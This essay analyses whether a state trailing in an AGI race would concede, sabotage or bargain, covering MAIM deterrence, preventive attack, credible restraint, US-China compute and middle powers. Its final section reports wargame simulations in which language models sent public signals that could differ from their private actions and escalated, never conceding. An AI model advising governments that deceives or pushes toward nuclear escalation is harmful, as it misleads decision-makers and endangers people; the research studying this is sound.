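Only the last row describes submission in Richardson's sense, although adopting the leader's systems or striking a bargain would also hold down a state's AI spending. Some models leave out most of these responses. In a RAND report on the race to AGI, for example, each side decides whether to accelerate by weighing the advantage of moving first against the risks it sees.

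### Stopping the leader instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a trailing power to sabotage the leader's AI project. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it could dominate everyone else, or endanger them if it lost control, so its rivals have reason to wreck the project in either case. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists the expected means of sabotage, from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

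If this deterrence works, the leader gives way. Suppose a superintelligence project costs 500 and would be worth 2,000 if it succeeded. If rivals can wreck it with probability p, its expected return is 2,000(1 − p) − 500, which is positive only if p is below 75%. The trailing side needs a reliable way to find and damage the leader's computing power, but doesn't have to match it. The leader could weaken the threat by hiding the work or spreading it over many sites.

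MAIM's critics object to it for different reasons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to a world in which great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would put resilience first, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* doubts that deterrence can work, because a government may consider losing its sovereignty worse than the threatened destruction.

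*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models a similar doubt. Suppose a first strike in a nuclear standoff has a 50% chance of success. Ignoring the cost of preparing it, the strike is justified only if the prize outweighs the damage that would follow a failure, so doubling the damage doubles the prize required. In the paper's model of the AGI race, if the leader's AI works, the follower is completely dominated and cannot retaliate. If the AI goes wrong, the follower suffers the disaster too. Waiting therefore doesn't protect a state from the disaster, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision to deploy.

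That result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that a state cannot make the race safer by holding back. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman it can, because a close rival makes the leader cut its precautions, so a follower that dropped back would reduce the danger to itself. The second is that the follower has no way to retaliate. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is an attempt to give it one before the leader is dominant.

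### A lead that keeps growing

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., 2025) starts from what happens once AI has automated most AI research. If the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, the leader's advantage can only grow, until it becomes a decisive strategic advantage. This gives a definite cause for the leader's acceleration, which in Richardson's equations looked like a by-product of the algebra.

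They expect a race between superpowers to end with one side winning decisively, humanity losing control of the AI, or the trailing powers starting a war. War is likely if progress is predictable or the leader's work is visible, because the trailing powers will then realise that waiting means total defeat. None of these endings involves a superpower choosing to submit. A state with a decisive advantage might impose its terms, but its rivals would by then have no choice about accepting them.

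All of this assumes that access to AI overwhelmingly determines the outcome. Amadori and colleagues accept that events would be harder to predict if AI stopped improving before it could automate research. Others question whether the lead would keep growing. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a split between people who expect rivals to copy each breakthrough quickly and people who expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that current security cannot stop states from stealing models, and that a state about to fall behind would also consider sabotage or missile strikes. The risks of theft and attack make a decisive lead less likely than supporters of racing suppose.

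### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) give the most reassuring estimate in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They identified the variables that create pressure for preventive war, applied them to three AGI scenarios, and concluded that war is unlikely. They also found that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. If they are right, the leader may be the more likely attacker, and a trailing state might be attacked even if it tried to catch up quietly.

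A simple calculation suggests why a trailing state might not attack the leader. Suppose losing the race would do the trailing state 1,000 units of harm if AGI proved decisive and none otherwise. An attack would do it 300 units of harm and have an even chance of stopping the leader. If q is the probability that AGI proves decisive, the expected harm is 1,000q from waiting and 300 + 500q from attacking. Attacking is the better choice only if q is above 60%. If the war would do 600 units of harm, perhaps because the leader has nuclear weapons, attacking is never the better choice, even for a government certain that AGI will be decisive.

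The risk of a preventive attack therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, concluded from the RAND work that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could itself make an attack more likely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about what AGI will be like might make preventive action more tempting, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure.

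*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the low estimate. It calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating, since a state that races because it thinks superintelligence would be decisive must expect its rivals to think so too. It suggests that a race might avoid conflict if the rivals don't understand what is at stake, if development is secret or if the race is close. The disagreement is hard to settle because no government has yet faced this technology.

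### Expecting the other side to accept

Some people expect a decisive lead to make a rival give up. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States build a clear lead and then offer China a deal, once China could see that it would not win. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested that a coalition of democracies get ahead and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined it, until its remaining adversaries were better off giving up the competition.

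Both proposals combine pressure with benefits for the trailing side, so they are closer to the pact Stafford and Trager describe than to Richardson's submission, in which the trailing side gets nothing. But once the leader is certain of victory, it has little reason to offer anything for a concession.

A belief in winner-takes-all competition may also undermine these proposals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that states with this belief will feel they cannot let anyone else build superintelligence first. A government persuaded by Aschenbrenner's premises could accept the deal, but it could equally attack before its rival's lead became decisive.

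### When conceding would make sense

A trailing government would probably concede only if it could see the gap, faced a leader that could use the gap against it, could not close the gap, and believed that conceding would leave it reasonably safe.

Secrecy makes the first condition difficult to meet, because a hidden lead can't frighten a rival. Large data centres are easy to see, but they don't show how good the models inside them are, and developers sometimes hold back their strongest models. A government might therefore learn about the gap too late to respond, or imagine one that doesn't exist. Openness is also dangerous, because a visible and growing gap also leads to war in the analysis by Amadori and colleagues. A leader hoping for submission would want its rival to discover the gap only after an attack had become useless. It would be very hard to keep the lead secret for that long and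 then reveal it convincingly.

Nuclear weapons matter mainly for the second condition. An AI lead would let one nuclear power dictate terms to another only if the AI protected the leader almost perfectly from retaliation. SIPRI estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads in early 2025. Suppose China could launch all of them and the leader could stop each one independently with the same probability.

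| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 6% |

A surprise attack that destroyed most of the warheads on the ground would leave fewer for missile defences to stop, but the leading power would still have to trust defences it had never tested in war. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that in conventional fighting, an AGI might find the way through an enemy's defences with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

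Faster military progress could change this. In a paper on international security, OpenAI considers a future in which a century of military science happens every decade. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, whose value as a deterrent depends on their being hard to find. At that pace, before the last submarine first deployed, military science would have reached a point that, at today's pace, it would reach only fifty years after that submarine was due to retire. The same acceleration would magnify small leads, so that a seven-month lead would amount to almost six years of progress at today's pace. Governments would also have very little time to notice, argue and decide, and negotiating a concession usually takes longer than ordering an attack.

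The third condition depends on how easily techniques spread. A state that steals a model gets the results of years of research at once, as the Soviet Union did through its atomic spies, but it doesn't get the chips. If the leader has five times as much computing power, it can run about five times as many copies of the same model, and if those copies do research, it may pull ahead again. Theft is therefore most useful to a state that already has a lot of computing power, and a state with very little would have more reason to regard the gap as permanent.

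Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the fourth condition in detail. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using overwhelming AI power to threaten other countries' survival. They don't assume that such power is possible, and they see restraint as a way to make preventive war less likely, not as a favour to adversaries.

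One difficulty is that a government may gain far more by breaking a public promise than it would lose. Suppose an aggressive government values using its advantage at 1,000 and would lose 50 in reputation by breaking its promise not to. It would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough and then break it, so its rivals would learn almost nothing from the promise. For the promise to be believable, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000. Voters might not impose such a penalty, since they may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the result benefits their own country.

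Patell and Guest also point out that governments change. Even a sincere promise may not bind the next president, or the same president after several years of growing power. They therefore consider measures that would make trampling difficult or impossible, though some need technology that doesn't exist yet. One nearer-term idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that AI models have to follow. Forethought, a research organisation, mentions the option of putting American data centres where other countries could easily attack them, so that the United States would lose something valuable if it broke its word.

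Reassuring a rival is easier when the threat is uncertain. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that decisive AI is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first and a 40% chance that it would then use it for conquest. The combined chance is 10%. If reassurance halves the rival's estimate for conquest to 20%, the combined chance falls to 5%, which may be enough to prevent a war. Patell and Guest find that believable restraint is hardest to achieve when everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain decisive AI.

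There are strong reasons to doubt that a trailing power would concede an AI race. A government that sees a 10% chance of being dominated has little reason to give up its AI programme. One that is sure it will be dominated has good reason to seek terms, but that is when it can least trust the terms it is offered. The conditions for peace are easier to meet than the conditions for concession, because a state can decide against attacking and keep competing.

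### The United States and China

China is behind but has not stopped responding. In early 2025, an Epoch AI survey of large AI computing clusters found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China had 15%. The survey covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and both countries have built much more since, so the present shares could be quite different. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, a much smaller gap than the one in chips.

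The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It relaxed the policy in December 2025, when Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Earlier that year, Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. Like Meta, China apparently did not want to depend on a rival's product, even a useful one.

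Chip controls make computing power more expensive for China, so in Richardson's terms they add to its fatigue. A slowdown in Chinese AI under the controls therefore would not show that China had been overawed. Better evidence would be how its developers responded when chips became easier to buy.

Official statements don't suggest submission either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He has also said that the United States leads China and will continue to. China's 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Governments have good reason to sound confident, so their statements are weaker evidence than what their companies build.

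In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. Such talks are a form of bargaining and don't require either side to accept that it has lost. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper had gone further, calling for a rapid move to a new détente based on AI arms control. Japan's experience in 1922 suggests that such a deal is easiest while the trailing side still has something the leader wants it to give up.

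In the ratio version of Richardson's equations, a gap in computing power widens if σ(1 + r²) is greater than 2, where σ is China's submissiveness and r is the difference between the two sides' shares divided by their sum. If the leader has 75% and China has 15%, r is 60/90, or 0.67, and the gap widens only if σ is above about 1.38. The true shares are uncertain, so the table also gives results for other shares.

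| Leader's and trailing side's shares | Relative gap | Gap widens if σ is above | Trailing side stops reacting if σ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 0.33 | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| 75% and 15% | 0.67 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| 80% and 10% | 0.78 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| 90% and 5% | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

Nobody has measured σ for China or for any other country in an AI race, so these figures are not a forecast. The fact that China is still building doesn't show that its σ is below 1.5, because it has many other reasons to build, from economic growth to a wish for independence. The equations also assume that the two countries have the same coefficients, which they surely don't.

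Computing power may also be the wrong measure. On Epoch's index, the relative gap between DeepSeek's V4 Pro and the best model at the time was only 4%. That percentage means little, because the index has no natural zero, so a score of 160 doesn't represent twice the ability of a score of 80. But a Chinese official who compared models would get a very different impression from one who counted chips, and might see no reason to give way.

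### Submission or trade

Most countries are not trying to build frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can still influence how others use AI, for example through the size of its market or its regulations. These countries could compete only at great expense, so they usually have to choose how to depend on others.

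A middle power could commit fully to one superpower. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes this as building on that country's AI in return for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. The middle power gives up trying to develop its own specialities or form a bloc with others. This appears to be trade, and many governments already buy fighter aircraft on similar terms.

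Amadori and colleagues call the military version of this choice the "Vassal's Wager" and think it a poor bet. For it to succeed, the patron has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. If the chances of these were 50%, 80% and 80%, the wager would succeed 32% of the time. Even then, the middle power would have no protection against a patron that decided to violate its sovereignty. Their argument is strongest if AI leads to a decisive advantage. If it doesn't, the patron still needs customers and allies, and the middle power keeps some influence.

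The mapping study cites Leicht's argument that pursuing AI sovereignty is a miscalculation that leaves middle powers on a "permanent periphery". But Chatham House argues for sovereign AI strategies, by which it means the ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with national interests. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a country can use foreign models and still control where they run and what they are allowed to do.

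Middle powers also have things to sell. Chatham House mentions the Gulf states' cheap energy and the cool climates of Canada, Sweden and Finland, which reduce the energy that data centres need. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay by Forethought, argues that the makers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the value they create. Since most of the factories and other inputs that AI makes more productive are outside the United States, much of the gain could go to other countries. The essay advises middle powers to build more of this physical infrastructure, keep any nuclear deterrent they have and not try to develop frontier AI themselves. Its optimistic conclusion depends on several AI companies competing on price, because a single dominant supplier could keep far more of the gain.

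Some countries avoid choosing a patron. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which delay commitments, align with a major power only on some issues, and act as go-betweens on rules and standards. This is hard to explain as submission, because a country that had given way would have no reason to keep its options open.

A change in the terms would show more clearly whether a country was trading or submitting. If its supplier doubled the price or demanded support in an unrelated dispute, a trading partner would look for another supplier or start building its own system, while a submissive country would accept. The difference depends heavily on whether alternatives exist. Open-weight models currently provide one, though they run a few months behind the leading systems. Without them, an ordinary commercial contract could turn into submission even if neither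 government intended it.

### Language models that never conceded

No state has yet faced a decisive AI lead, so researchers have little to observe directly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead ran simulations in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. One power had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, in scenarios that included a struggle over resources, a test of an alliance and a threat to a regime's survival.

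On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Neither could see the other's choice until both had moved. The thirty or so actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a random accident occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one.

No model ever surrendered or made even a minimal concession, although eight of the available actions involved giving something up. The mildest action chosen was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

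Payne also found that superior strength did not help a player whose opponent thought it would never use that strength. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had 57% of the nuclear strength to its opponents' 43%, but it lost all four of its games against the other two models because they had learned that it would hold back. When a scenario set a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply and won six games out of eight. Richardson's bracket contains only quantities of arms, so it can't represent the difference between a strong side that will fight and one that won't.

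Of the models tested, GPT-5.2 came closest to submission, in the games without a deadline. When it played against itself in the alliance scenario, one side slowly lost territory for forty turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. That side stopped matching its opponent but never formally conceded anything. Fear of a stronger rival probably didn't cause this, because the model showed the same restraint when it was the stronger side. Payne suspects that training had taught the model to avoid escalation.

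These games are weak evidence about governments. The samples were small, at four and eight games, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of time pressure and scenario. Players sometimes read in their instructions that an opportunity might not come again, which encourages boldness. Every game also ended with a winner, so a player had little to gain by conceding, whereas a real country that concedes must still feed its population and may recover its position later. Unlike governments, the models had no cabinet or voters to answer to and no people who could die in a war.

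Payne stresses that the scenarios are artificial and that researchers need to compare such simulations with human behaviour. He cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The results may be more relevant to the advice governments get from AI than to their own decisions. Defence ministries are already exploring AI for planning and analysis, and a leader in a losing position who consulted models like these might never hear the case for giving way.
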